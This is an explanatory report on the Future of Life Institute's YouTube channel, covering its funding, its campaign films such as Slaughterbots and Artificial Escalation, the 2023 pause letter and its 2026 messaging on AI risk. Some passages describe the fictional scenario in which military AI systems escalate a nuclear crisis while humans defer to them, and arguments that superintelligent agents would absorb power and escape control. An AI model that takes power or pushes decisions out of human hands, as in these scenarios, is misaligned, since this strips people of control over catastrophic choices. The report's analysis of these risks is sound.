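# The Future of Life Institute's YouTube channel: strategy, audience and messages on AI risk

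## What is the channel, and how did it turn from conference talks to campaign films?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). It funds research, lobbies in Washington and Brussels, organizes open letters and runs a YouTube channel, which carries short fiction films, campaign videos, explainers, recorded talks and a long-running interview podcast. Five people founded FLI in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the early Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI's *2024 Annual Report* still lists all five on the board, with Tegmark as president and Aguirre as executive director. They describe their aim as steering "transformative technology towards benefiting life" and keeping it from causing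 very large-scale disasters.

A few large gifts have paid for most of the work. Elon Musk announced $10 million for AI safety research grants in January 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a large unconditional donation, part of which became an endowment. FLI then relied largely on that money. In 2024 it took in about $85,000 and spent $17.4 million. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, $45.2 million of its $45.4 million in revenue in 2025 came from the Lightcone Foundation, a nonprofit on whose board Aguirre also sits.

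Some terms recur throughout the videos. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack.

FLI's message also appears in videos outside its own channel. FLI's view counts for its best-known films combine views from several platforms, and other creators have used FLI's money to make videos for their own channels. On its *Communications* page, the Future of Life Institute lists its own videos and those by other creators together, as videos it produced "ourselves, or in collaboration with other content creators".

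### From conference recordings to the first campaigns

FLI first used the channel to store recordings of its conferences for AI researchers. The earliest conference brought 79 people to Puerto Rico in January 2015 and produced an open letter on keeping AI beneficial, a list of research priorities and Musk's donation. Outreach to the general public made up only 3% of the $2.9 million FLI spent that year, and most of that 3% went to a news website, according to FLI's *2015 Making a Difference Annual Report*.

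Two years later FLI gathered 146 researchers, economists, philosophers and technology executives at Asilomar, California, and posted the talks and panel discussions on YouTube. A panel on superintelligence drew over 300,000 views within the year, according to FLI's *2017 Making a Difference Annual Report*. FLI's website featured few videos in this period. The two oldest entries in its *Archives* date from March 2016, and the next dates from June 2017.

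In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave FLI $100,000 for general support. Open Philanthropy's staff were impressed by the Puerto Rico conference, which they thought had led prominent people to take AI safety more seriously. They were less sure about FLI's planned news operation. They thought better material could help because media discussion of AI risk was often poorly informed, but what FLI had published so far did not seem likely to improve press coverage. They added that FLI's work in this area was young and that they could be wrong.

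Open Philanthropy's staff had stronger doubts about FLI's nuclear weapons campaign, which aimed to persuade universities, cities and individuals to stop investing in companies that make new weapons systems. They understood the theory to be that stigma would push decision-makers toward smaller arsenals, but guessed that the link between successful divestment and nuclear policy was weak. They thought FLI's ability to bring attention and credibility to a subject had served AI safety well, but that other subjects did not necessarily lack either. A year later, FLI released its first campaign videos, whose stated purpose was also to create stigma.

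FLI showed its first campaign film to diplomats in June 2017, during the second round of United Nations negotiations on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. In the five-minute video, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts urged the delegates to support the ban. The conference adopted the treaty in July by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. It is hard to credit the video with any of those votes, since the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons had led the push for the negotiations and FLI had already delivered a letter from thousands of scientists in March. *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute fictional film about lethal autonomous weapons, followed in November. The AI researcher Stuart Russell presented it at another UN meeting, and it then went viral. In FLI's annual report for 2017, Tegmark used the word "stigmatize" to describe the aim of both the nuclear work and the autonomous weapons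 work. Outreach and education now took 26% of FLI's $2 million budget, and FLI spent that money mainly on its website and educational videos.

### Nuclear history, a podcast and the turn to AI

The channel turned to campaign films gradually after *Slaughterbots*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists about two videos a year in its *Archives* for 2018 to 2022, and apart from a *Slaughterbots* sequel in late 2021, the best-documented ones are not about AI. They include *What if We Nuke a City?* (2019), *How We Saved the Ozone Layer* (2021) and *The Story of Nuclear Winter* (2022). Some accompanied the Future of Life Award, which FLI gives to people who reduced some great danger and got little recognition for it. In 2022 the award went to eight people who had developed and popularized the science of nuclear winter, the long global cooling that could follow a nuclear war. That July, FLI released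 *These 8 People May Have Saved Your Life* (2022).

FLI's steadier product was its podcast, which it dates to 2015. By 2018 FLI had two series, a monthly discussion of existential risks with Ariel Conn and a new one by Lucas Perry on value alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals fit human values. Together they had 83,000 listens that year, nearly three times the 2017 figure, according to FLI's *2018 Making a Difference Annual Report*. FLI relaunched the podcast under its own name in 2022. Its *2022 Annual Report* also describes a wider restructuring and new hires that year. Gus Docker became the regular host, interviewing researchers, policy experts and philosophers at length. Much of what FLI now uploads to YouTube is full podcast episodes and short clips from them.

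AI became the main subject of the films in 2023. That March, FLI published the pause letter, as it became known, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. *Artificial Escalation*, a fictional film about AI in nuclear command systems, followed in July. *The AI Pause. What's Next?* and *Regulate AI Now* came out within a week of each other in September. The year's last film, listed on FLI's *Our content* page as *How two films saved the world from nuclear war*, looks back to the 1980s and comes closest to explaining why FLI makes films.

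The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its 2023 award to the creators of two films from 1983, *WarGames* and *The Day After*. Under the heading "Power of storytelling for social change", FLI's *2023 Annual Report* argues that both films made the consequences of nuclear war vivid to the public and to policymakers, that leaders then took preventive action, and that stories about present dangers could do the same. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures program, said that artists can "inspire our leaders to step up and take action". The report offers no evidence that the films changed what leaders did, although the analogy depends on that claim.

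FLI had by then been seeking out screenwriters for some time. In 2022 it recommended a $170,000 grant for Hollywood, Health & Society, a University of Southern California program that gives the entertainment industry factual advice for storylines. The two organizations also ran a screenwriting competition with the Writers Guild of America East. The contest asked for scripts set in a positive future, and first prize went to a pilot about a murder mystery in a small utopian town in Pennsylvania.

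In the communications chapter of its 2023 report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that since the pause letter it had worked with people inside and outside the organization on content "which advances our specific policy and reputational goals". Its examples were newspaper op-eds, press interviews and the video marking six months since the letter. So FLI counted that video as advocacy, alongside an op-ed by its executive director calling for slower AI development. FLI's communications page says the team provides accurate information, follows "evidence-based strategies of risk communication" and emphasises positive steps. A single video can serve both purposes.

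### Working through other people's channels

FLI has always sought viewers beyond its own subscribers. When Tegmark published *Life 3.0* in 2017, he condensed its main ideas into a video about superintelligence for MinutePhysics, a popular YouTube channel of short hand-drawn science explainers. The video had over 700,000 views by the end of the year, more than twice as many as the Asilomar panel.

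From May to August 2024, FLI ran a contest called Superintelligence Imagined for work in any medium that would explain the risks of superintelligence to the general public. It drew over 180 entries, including videos, games, graphic novels and short stories, and FLI awarded $70,000 to six winners. The $20,000 grand prize went to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's short film set in the writers' room of a television show like *Black Mirror*. A second contest, with $100,000 in prizes, asked for creative work based on Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* and closed in late 2025.

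FLI itself released few new videos in the meantime. The site's archive lists three between November 2023 and July 2025. The web page for FLI's *Slaughterbots* (2017) lists three more: a session from the South by Southwest festival, a talk by Tegmark at the Web Summit technology conference and a video based on Aguirre's essay. That makes about six in twenty months, and at least two were conference recordings, as in the early days.

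The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then made paid collaboration permanent. In its March 2025 newsletter, FLI invited applications to the Digital Media Accelerator, a program that pays independent creators to make content about AI risk. The *Digital Media Accelerator* page suggests formats such as a YouTube explainer series, a TikTok account with daily AI news or a podcast for general listeners. FLI prefers creators who already have a following and will regularly bring up AI safety in their normal output, and it requires the creators it funds to disclose the support.

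On the same page, FLI says companies are "recklessly racing" toward AGI that they cannot control, and it presents "Tool AI" as the alternative, meaning controllable systems that help people and do not replace them. Since September 2026 FLI has given priority to applications on three topics: the industry's "race-to-replace", harms and incidents from advanced systems, and loss of control. The published terms contain nothing about FLI approving scripts, but creators who depend on the money know which subjects are likely to be funded.

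By April 2026 FLI had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Other AI safety groups were doing much the same. For the previous decade, the movement's donors had mostly tried to persuade universities, governments and AI labs. The experience of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that has worked with FLI, shows the appeal of the new approach. All the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. Some of the creators are now close to full-time advocates. Mateus De Sousa, a fellow in a separate training program for AI safety communicators, got FLI funding to continue full-time for a year, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. In May 2026 FLI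 also announced the *AI Narrative Project* (2026), a $250,000 grant to engage storytellers who would cover AI safety in mass media.

### Frequent explainers since mid-2025

From late July to late October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Archives* list nine videos, more than in the previous twenty months. The titles had also changed, and now resembled those on commercial YouTube channels. On one day in October the site added *ChatGPT in a robot does exactly what experts warned* and the Future of Life Institute's *7 Laws To Stop AI From Killing Us All* (2025). By November FLI was making highlight reels from its podcast, and its policy director, Mark Brakel, had a weekly video series on LinkedIn, as FLI told subscribers in the Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025).

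Early in 2026 FLI moved into advertising with Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. It announced the campaign in its *DoW vs. Anthropic* newsletter and gave it separate social media accounts, so this material also reaches people who never see the main channel.

The *Future of Life Institute* page on socialdiscovery.app, a third-party tracker, lists ten uploads from May 2026, which give some idea of an ordinary month. They include full podcast episodes, what look like shorter clips from interviews, two videos from that year's South by Southwest, and explainers such as *Why the job market is collapsing* and *How AI could end democracy forever*. The channel was therefore still posting conference talks. The six videos FLI featured on its communications page as of October 2026, all from March to June, were about jobs, diplomacy, making AI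 good for humanity and (twice) why AI has not cured cancer.

### What FLI spends on communications

FLI's spending on communications has grown along with its total budget, though its accounts have sorted the money differently from year to year.

| Year | Total spending | Closest category in FLI's accounts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.9 million | Outreach (3%) | about $0.1 million |
| 2017 | $2 million | Outreach and education (26%) | about $0.5 million |
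| 2022 | $4.4 million | Media and outreach (15%) | about $0.7 million |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | Scientific and technical education and outreach | $3.2 million |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | Scientific and technical education and outreach | $2.1 million |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | Marketing and communications | $5.8 million |

These figures also cover work outside the YouTube channel, such as websites and press, so none of them is the channel's budget. The categories also differ between years. The 2022 and 2025 accounts list staff pay separately, while the 2023 and 2024 accounts divide spending by program and probably include staff pay in these figures. Grants to other charities, at $26.7 million, contributed most to the jump in the 2025 total. Marketing and communications was the next largest item at $5.8 million, ahead of payroll. The audited accounts do not split that amount between videos,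 advertising and other work, or show which line includes the accelerator's payments to creators.

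## What did the Slaughterbots films show, and was their scenario fair?

*Slaughterbots* was the idea of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He thought that opponents of lethal autonomous weapons were failing to explain the danger to officials, journalists or the public. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled a very senior US Defense Department official telling him, with a straight face, that the department's experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell wanted to replace that image with something more realistic. He worried instead that, because software can direct any number of autonomous drones without pilots, a few people could use them to kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

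Russell wrote a one-page outline and took it to Space Digital, a British production company. Not much of the outline survived. Matt Wood wrote the script, Stewart Sugg directed the film and FLI paid for the production. Space Digital came up with the opening scene and probably the title, which was one of ten or fifteen names the group considered for the weapons.

### The 2017 film

The film came out on November 12, 2017, and runs for just under eight minutes. It opens like a product launch, with the head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, showing an audience a palm-sized drone. The drone has face recognition and a small shaped charge, an explosive that concentrates its force in one direction. It dodges about, then blasts open the skull of a mannequin. The executive says that nuclear weapons are now "obsolete" and that a $25 million order of "unstoppable" drones can kill half a city.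 Unknown attackers then get the technology and use it to kill members of Congress from one party and, later, student activists. All the drones are computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand.

Russell appears for the last forty seconds. He says the film is "more than just speculation" because it shows the result of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist. He says AI could do enormous good, even in defense, but that letting machines choose to kill people would be "devastating to our security and freedom".

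FLI and its partners timed the release for a meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty through which governments discuss limits on particular kinds of arms. According to GeekWire's *Killer drones unleashed*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an advocacy group, was pressing diplomats there to act quickly on a ban. The diplomats saw the film and agreed to continue the talks the following year. Russell called that a small victory, because the forum works by consensus and any one country could have ended the talks.

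Crowder asked Russell whether he agreed with the executive that nothing could stop the drones. "Well, of course, he would say that," Russell replied, but he knew of no effective countermeasure either. A Navy laser could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and he thought engineers could harden small ones against electromagnetic pulses. He estimated that a wartime crash program could produce something like the film's weapon in under two years, without any research breakthroughs.

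### The dispute in IEEE Spectrum

Six weeks after the film's release, Paul Scharre responded with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He wrote that the video "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

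Scharre accepted that the technology existed but objected to four of the plot's assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defense would exist, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blow holes in walls to let the small ones through, and Scharre's answer was to use more than one layer of defense.

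He also thought a treaty was the wrong remedy. Hobby drones and the software to guide them were already so common that nobody could keep terrorists from building crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can stop them from driving cars into crowds. He added that a ban might not even cover the weapons in the film, because they pick out their targets fairly precisely. The Daily Signal's *Why the Effort to Ban 'Killer Robots' in Warfare Is Misguided* made a similar point. Campaigners said autonomous weapons could never obey the laws of war, which require attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, yet the drones in their own film appeared to do both.

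Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, with FLI's Anthony Aguirre, Max Tegmark and Ariel Conn. *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* concentrated on whether the drones could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction", which the four of them and many other experts still found plausible. The argument is that ten thousand piloted drones need about ten thousand pilots, while a few people could launch ten thousand autonomous ones. Russell had told Crowder that anyone with a few dozen drones "may as well" fly them by hand, and that only an attacker who wanted tens of thousands would have to make them autonomous.

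The four authors drew on that reasoning to defend a treaty, and called Scharre's claim that a ban would fail "inconsistent with the historical record". Russell's usual example was the Chemical Weapons Convention. He told Crowder that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but that the treaty stops countries from mass-producing the weapons, partly because chemical companies have to check who is placing large orders. A drone treaty could work the same way and would not need to catch every amateur. Russell later suggested to Breaking Defense (*Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, 2019) that international inspectors could look for covert factories.

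Scharre and Russell were partly arguing about different weapons. Scharre was right that no treaty would stop a terrorist from building drones in a workshop, but Russell had not claimed that it would. Russell's case depended on somebody building the drones by the thousand, and the film spends little time on why a government would do that or how it would lose control of them.

Scharre ended the exchange in February 2018 with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, which cited two recent attacks by armed groups: one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria, and one with three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more such attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, and eventually drones that cooperate in swarms, but he still thought it unlikely that such groups could reach the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Scharre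 thanked the four authors for a thoughtful reply and observed that both sides agreed on what was technically feasible. They disagreed about how governments and other institutions would respond, which engineering alone cannot settle. The exchange stayed friendly, and FLI later interviewed Scharre at length on its podcast.

### Other early verdicts

*The Economist* judged in December 2017 that the film was only slightly ahead of the technology of the time. One prototype from a US research program weighed less than 30 grams, but turbulence from its own rotors destabilized it near walls. No drones could yet coordinate like those in the film. The magazine expected the idea to seem "a lot less fictional" by 2022, and doubted that arms control could prevent it.

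In April 2018, staff at a Swiss government drone center tested the explosive by setting off a three-gram shaped charge against a model of a head. They concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. Russell told Breaking Defense the following year that the Swiss had "made some to see if they would work — and they do". That overstates the result, because the Swiss tested only the charge, which was probably the easiest part of the weapon to get right.

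Other reviewers were more concerned with the tone. Matt McFarland of CNN called *Slaughterbots* perhaps the most nightmarish film of 2017 and wrote that the campaign had taken a "sensationalistic" turn. Its supporters had circulated open letters about "armed quadcopters" in academic language in 2015, but two years later they were warning of "slaughterbots". Portside (2017) reposted a commentary on the film from the website The Conversation, headed "Overactive Imagination Risks Panic and Distress". The criticism describes the tone fairly, though Russell had turned to drama because he thought the sober approach had failed.

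The Conversation also published the case for a ban. *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins* conceded that no weapons treaty is watertight, but credited the landmine treaty with halving the estimated number of casualties and changing the behavior of some countries that never joined. By the same logic, a ban on killer robots would shrink the stockpiles from which terrorists might get them.

### The 2021 sequel

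FLI released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, whose title imitates a line of computer code, on November 30, 2021, shortly before another round of UN talks. According to Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021), the film splices together fictional news clips in which drones and gun-carrying robots kill protesters and police, assassinate scientists and help rob banks. Once again, the users are mostly criminals and terrorists, and armies hardly appear.

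The sequel called on the UN to ban autonomous weapons that target people. That wording addresses one of Scharre's objections because it would cover the drones in the first film, however accurate they were. It would also allow autonomy in submarine or aerial combat, an exception Russell had suggested in 2017. DroneDJ reported that the Red Cross also wanted a ban and that New Zealand was pushing for one, but the superpowers were not.

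The fictional weapons' precision was again a problem in the sequel, whose drones can tell adults from children and armed people from unarmed ones. Hambling noted that viewers might welcome such drones because they would seem to kill fewer civilians than existing strikes do. Real ones might be too unreliable to use lawfully, and that unreliability may be a stronger reason for alarm than the precision shown in the films. An article from the Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, argues for classing armed autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction partly because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

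The UN talks ended in December 2021 without agreement on a ban, as Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) reported. The United States had proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" instead, according to Russell (2022).

### What has happened since

FLI later began to present the films as a prediction that had come true. In *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here*, FLI reminds readers that it warned the world in 2017 and adds that "Slaughterbots are now here". Its first example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that, according to a UN report, struck forces in Libya in 2020. FLI describes this as the first documented use of an autonomous weapon in a real military operation. Common Dreams was more careful and wrote that such weapons "may have" killed people there. One such strike is also very different from a swarm of drones that use face recognition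 to assassinate people. FLI calls all autonomous weapons "slaughterbots", which makes the film's scenario look closer to reality than it is.

Much better evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where drones cause about 80% of casualties. In July 2026, Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, reported that people still fly most of the small attack drones, by radio or through a fiber-optic cable, and an AI system takes over only for the final approach. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) also reported that drones in Ukraine could target people but that a human still directed them to do so. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes more autonomous drones that decide what to strike and when. Choussat classes even Russia's V2U, one of the more advanced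 models, as semi-autonomous.

Humans still pilot drones in battle because software has difficulty telling a camouflaged ally from an enemy, seeing through decoys and finding the weak point of an armored vehicle. Attacking civilians at random requires far less skill. Choussat thinks the technology for that is ready or very nearly so, and that ethics and a lack of military motive hold it back more than engineering does. This supports Russell's view that such weapons are feasible, but it also supports Scharre's doubt that governments would mass-produce them, since most have had no reason to.

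The film's prices look optimistic, though not absurd. Choussat puts a basic attack drone at about $500 and a module that guides it over the last stretch of its flight at about $500 more. At those prices, $25 million would buy 25,000 drones, enough to kill half of a town of 50,000 if each drone killed one person. Not all of them would, since defenses stop about 75% of some types before they reach a target.

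On this point, the war in Ukraine has supported Scharre more than Russell. Jamming has been the most important defense, and Ukraine has hung miles of netting over its roads, similar to Scharre's chicken wire. But the drones that get through have still transformed the fighting. Jamming doesn't work against drones that are controlled by cable or operate autonomously, and interceptors often cost more than the small drones they destroy. Nets and electromagnetic weapons can protect a particular place, but Choussat doubts that they could cover a city. The executive's word "unstoppable" was wrong in 2017 and is still wrong, but these defenses work best against drones that a human pilots by radio.

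Scharre has since accepted much of the argument about scale. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that autonomy could let one person launch a hundred drones, instead of each drone needing its own pilot. He also expected cheap drones to help weaker forces more than strong ones. But he expected only isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, and thought small tactical swarms were perhaps fifteen to twenty years away.

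Terrorists' use of the drones is the least tested part of the film's scenario. The war has made precision strikes ten to a hundred times cheaper, according to *Drones* (DSHR's Blog, 2024), which puts them within reach of armed groups and even individuals. Choussat thinks terrorists might buy or smuggle large numbers of drones, or get them from a friendly government, but he describes a mass attack on a city only as a possibility. In 2018, Scharre predicted more drone attacks but none on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, and so far he has been right.

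Governments have not adopted a treaty, so nobody has been able to test whether one would help. In December 2017 Russell put the odds of a ban within a decade at less than even. According to Choussat, by July 2026 the UN had done little more than condemn autonomous weapons in principle and had not settled what "autonomy" means. On its campaign website, *Slaughterbots are here*, FLI still urges governments to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

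Choussat's evidence also weakens the comparison with chemical weapons. Drones have ordinary civilian and military uses, and their makers buy parts from consumer supply chains so large that sanctions have failed to cut Russia off from the chips. Inspectors would have trouble telling a factory for delivery drones from one that could switch to weapons. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops drones, had the same fear but proposed a different response. He wanted governments to fund research on anti-drone systems early so that they could produce them quickly when needed.

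## What have the videos since 2023 said about advanced AI?

### Artificial Escalation, July 2023

FLI released *Artificial Escalation* on July 17, 2023. In the film, StratoEnergetics, the fictional drone maker from *Slaughterbots*, sells the US military an AI system called TLDR, which combines data from all the armed services and recommends what commanders should do next. China has a similar system. FLI made the film with Space Film & VFX and also published a backstory, which gives the timing of parts of the crisis to the second and cites the research behind it in footnotes.

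In the backstory, a Chinese drone malfunctions in October 2032 and strays into Taiwanese airspace, and Taiwan shoots it down. China responds with an AI hacking tool, meant as a limited test, which gets into the American nuclear command network through a fax machine in Nebraska. Each country's AI then interprets the other's defensive moves as signs of an attack. TLDR's designers have let it overreact because they assume a person can always refuse, but its operator accepts a jump to the second-highest alert level with "surprisingly little pushback". Less than half an hour after the drone strayed, both countries have nuclear forces on high alert and no reliable way to talk. A Chinese underwater drone then gets too close to an American submarine with 162 nuclear warheads aboard, explodes and sinks it.

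The danger here is that people stay formally in charge but stop making the decisions. *Artificial Escalation* (2023), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists op-ed that accompanied the film, describes humans giving up control "under the illusion that they still have it". It compares the risk to the 2010 "flash crash", when competing trading algorithms wiped trillions of dollars off the stock market in under an hour. It also notes that there is no real data on nuclear war between AI systems, so developers would have to train them on simulations.

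FLI's evidence supports individual parts of the film's story better than the whole plot. The US military does have a program to connect sensors from all its services in one network, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had studied most of the risks in the film. But the plot also depends on several bad political decisions that make a crisis likely before AI speeds it up: China gives up its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and the United States gives Taiwan missiles that could carry nuclear warheads and refuses inspections.

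On its project page for *Artificial Escalation*, FLI asks countries to prohibit some uses of AI in nuclear command and to make sure that humans keep control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* disputes the premise, noting that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 never to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and arguing that the use of these weapons will always depend on politics. That is a fair answer to stories in which a machine launches the weapons. In FLI's story no machine has that authority, and the agreement would not stop commanders from deferring to AI, as they do in the story, on a series of smaller decisions about alert levels, cyberattacks and submarines.

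Tegmark explained the film to TIME in much the same way. But when the magazine asked for his biggest concern about AI, he said he feared that humanity would go extinct "in the coming decades" because companies were building superhuman AI that they did not understand. He did not mention nuclear command in that answer.

### The pause letter and the videos six months later

FLI had already made that fear public in the pause letter of March 2023. The letter warned of AI-generated propaganda, mass automation of jobs, human obsolescence and loss of control over civilization. It called for a six-month pause, independent audits, public money for safety research and government tracking of large pools of computing power. FLI counted over 33,000 signatures, including those of Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

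Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, and other critics called the open letter sensationalist and said it amplified a science-fiction scenario and drew attention away from present problems. FLI replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its work on the EU's AI Act. It told critics who thought AGI was hype that it assumed AGI was possible and would come sooner than many expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Some supposed signatories had never signed, which FLI blamed on a leak that let people add false names before the launch.

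Other critics thought the proposal would achieve little. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that the organizers of a debate on pausing AI could not find anyone to argue for the six-month version. AI companies would probably need longer than that to prepare their next big models anyway, and afterwards the race would resume. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wanted an indefinite halt. FLI answered a different objection, that China would catch up, by saying that six months was too short for anyone to do so, which also suggests that it was too short to change much.

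FLI hoped the letter would build political will for rules that it expected to take longer than six months. Tallinn later said he had supported the letter to publicize experts' fears and see how people responded.

Six months after its letter calling for an AI pause, FLI released two videos, *The AI Pause. What's Next?* on September 22, 2023, and *Regulate AI Now* on September 28. In its newsletter that month, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, FLI admitted that a pause "never materialized" and promoted a video calling on US lawmakers to regulate AI "before it's too late". In an accompanying statement, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), FLI asked governments to register large concentrations of computing power, audit powerful systems and license their release only if developers could prove them safe. In support, FLI cited polls in which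 most Americans distrusted the industry to regulate itself, and the companies' own statements about the risks.

FLI had first asked the companies to hold back voluntarily, but it now wanted lawmakers to restrain them. By March 2024, it had concluded that the leading developers cared most about speed and competitive advantage, and that "safety and responsibility will have to be imposed from the outside".

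### From a pause to a prohibition, 2025

In March 2025 Anthony Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and building controllable tools instead. On March 6, FLI added a video about it to its site, *We Can't Stop AI – Here's What To Do Instead* (2025). The title is consistent with the essay's case for stopping AGI if "AI" means the technology in general, since Aguirre wants to keep developing AI but rule out the kind that could replace people across the board.

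The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI released that October, is much shorter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Over 65,000 people had signed it by the start of November, and FLI counted 134,015 signatures by June 2026. Early signatories included Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry. FLI released a poll with the statement to show that Americans did not want superintelligence.

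This request went further than the pause because it had no end date. AI researchers disagree so widely about superintelligence that a broad consensus could take decades, and the statement does not say who would judge whether one existed. But the request was also narrower, since it applied only to superintelligence, while the pause letter would have stopped the training of the next ordinary chatbot.

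Aguirre also wrote a study that autumn, *Control Inversion*, to answer the claim that a country must build superintelligence before its rivals do. He argued that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it", so the winner of the race would not end up in control. FLI had argued more simply in 2023 that nobody "wins" by launching AI that may be uncontrollable. It returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Why the Superintelligence Race May Not Give Humans Power*.

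### The "pro-human" campaign, 2026

In March 2026 FLI and a coalition of other groups announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 33 principles. FLI's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* gives the declaration's five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty and holding AI companies responsible. Actors' and teachers' unions, faith groups, conservative broadcasters and AI researchers endorsed the declaration. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told the Washington Post that AI was "the only issue" on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

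According to the declaration, if companies replace people in more and more roles, power will collect in institutions that answer to nobody. FLI's videos covered both parts of this argument, with *How AI could end democracy forever* on May 13 and *Why the job market is collapsing* on May 22. Two talks from the South by Southwest festival presented an alternative. FLI uploaded them as *How we stop AI from replacing us* on May 27 and *Build AI tools, not replacements* on May 31. They accompanied *A Better Path for AI*, a framework that, according to FLI's *Pope Leo XIV on AI* newsletter, argues that the race to smarter-than-human AI is "neither inevitable nor desirable".

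The cancer videos dispute the industry's best argument for that race, AI executives' promise that superintelligence will cure cancer. FLI featured two of them, *The Embarrassingly Simple Reason AI Can't Cure Cancer* on March 25 and *Why it's SO hard to cure cancer* on April 1. In *AI vs Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that a shortage of intelligence is not the main obstacle. She points instead to the extreme complexity of biology, poor data and a medical system that often rewards the wrong things. She thinks AI can still help with drug discovery, clinical trials and paperwork. FLI calls the reality "more complicated — and more hopeful" than the promises.

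Family life was a newer subject. A podcast episode in May called chatbots a rival to the family, and one in June covered how AI companions use addictive design to trap users. FLI had also begun working with Florida state agencies on the psychological harms of companion apps.

FLI probably changed the subject partly because the public worries more about these topics. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships. FLI's 2026 videos cover both at length. These topics also suit a coalition whose members, as the Post noted, do not all share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

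FLI has added subjects more than it has replaced them. The pause letter had already warned about automation and human obsolescence, and in early 2025 FLI's newsletter featured a short film about AI replacing human labor. Loss of control also remained a subject in 2026. The recent episodes listed beside Javorsky's essay include *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us*, from October, and *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*, a November interview with Tegmark. FLI's practical demands have changed less than its slogans. It asked for audits of powerful AI systems in 2023, and in 2026 it praised Illinois lawmakers for voting to require annual audits. It also still relies heavily on polls, which show that people want regulation but can't establish whether the dangers are real.

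### Do the warnings match what experts think?

In April 2026 the Washington Post published an article about the movement to spread warnings about AI through online creators. It reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity, and think these forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. The article cites no survey to show that most experts hold this view.

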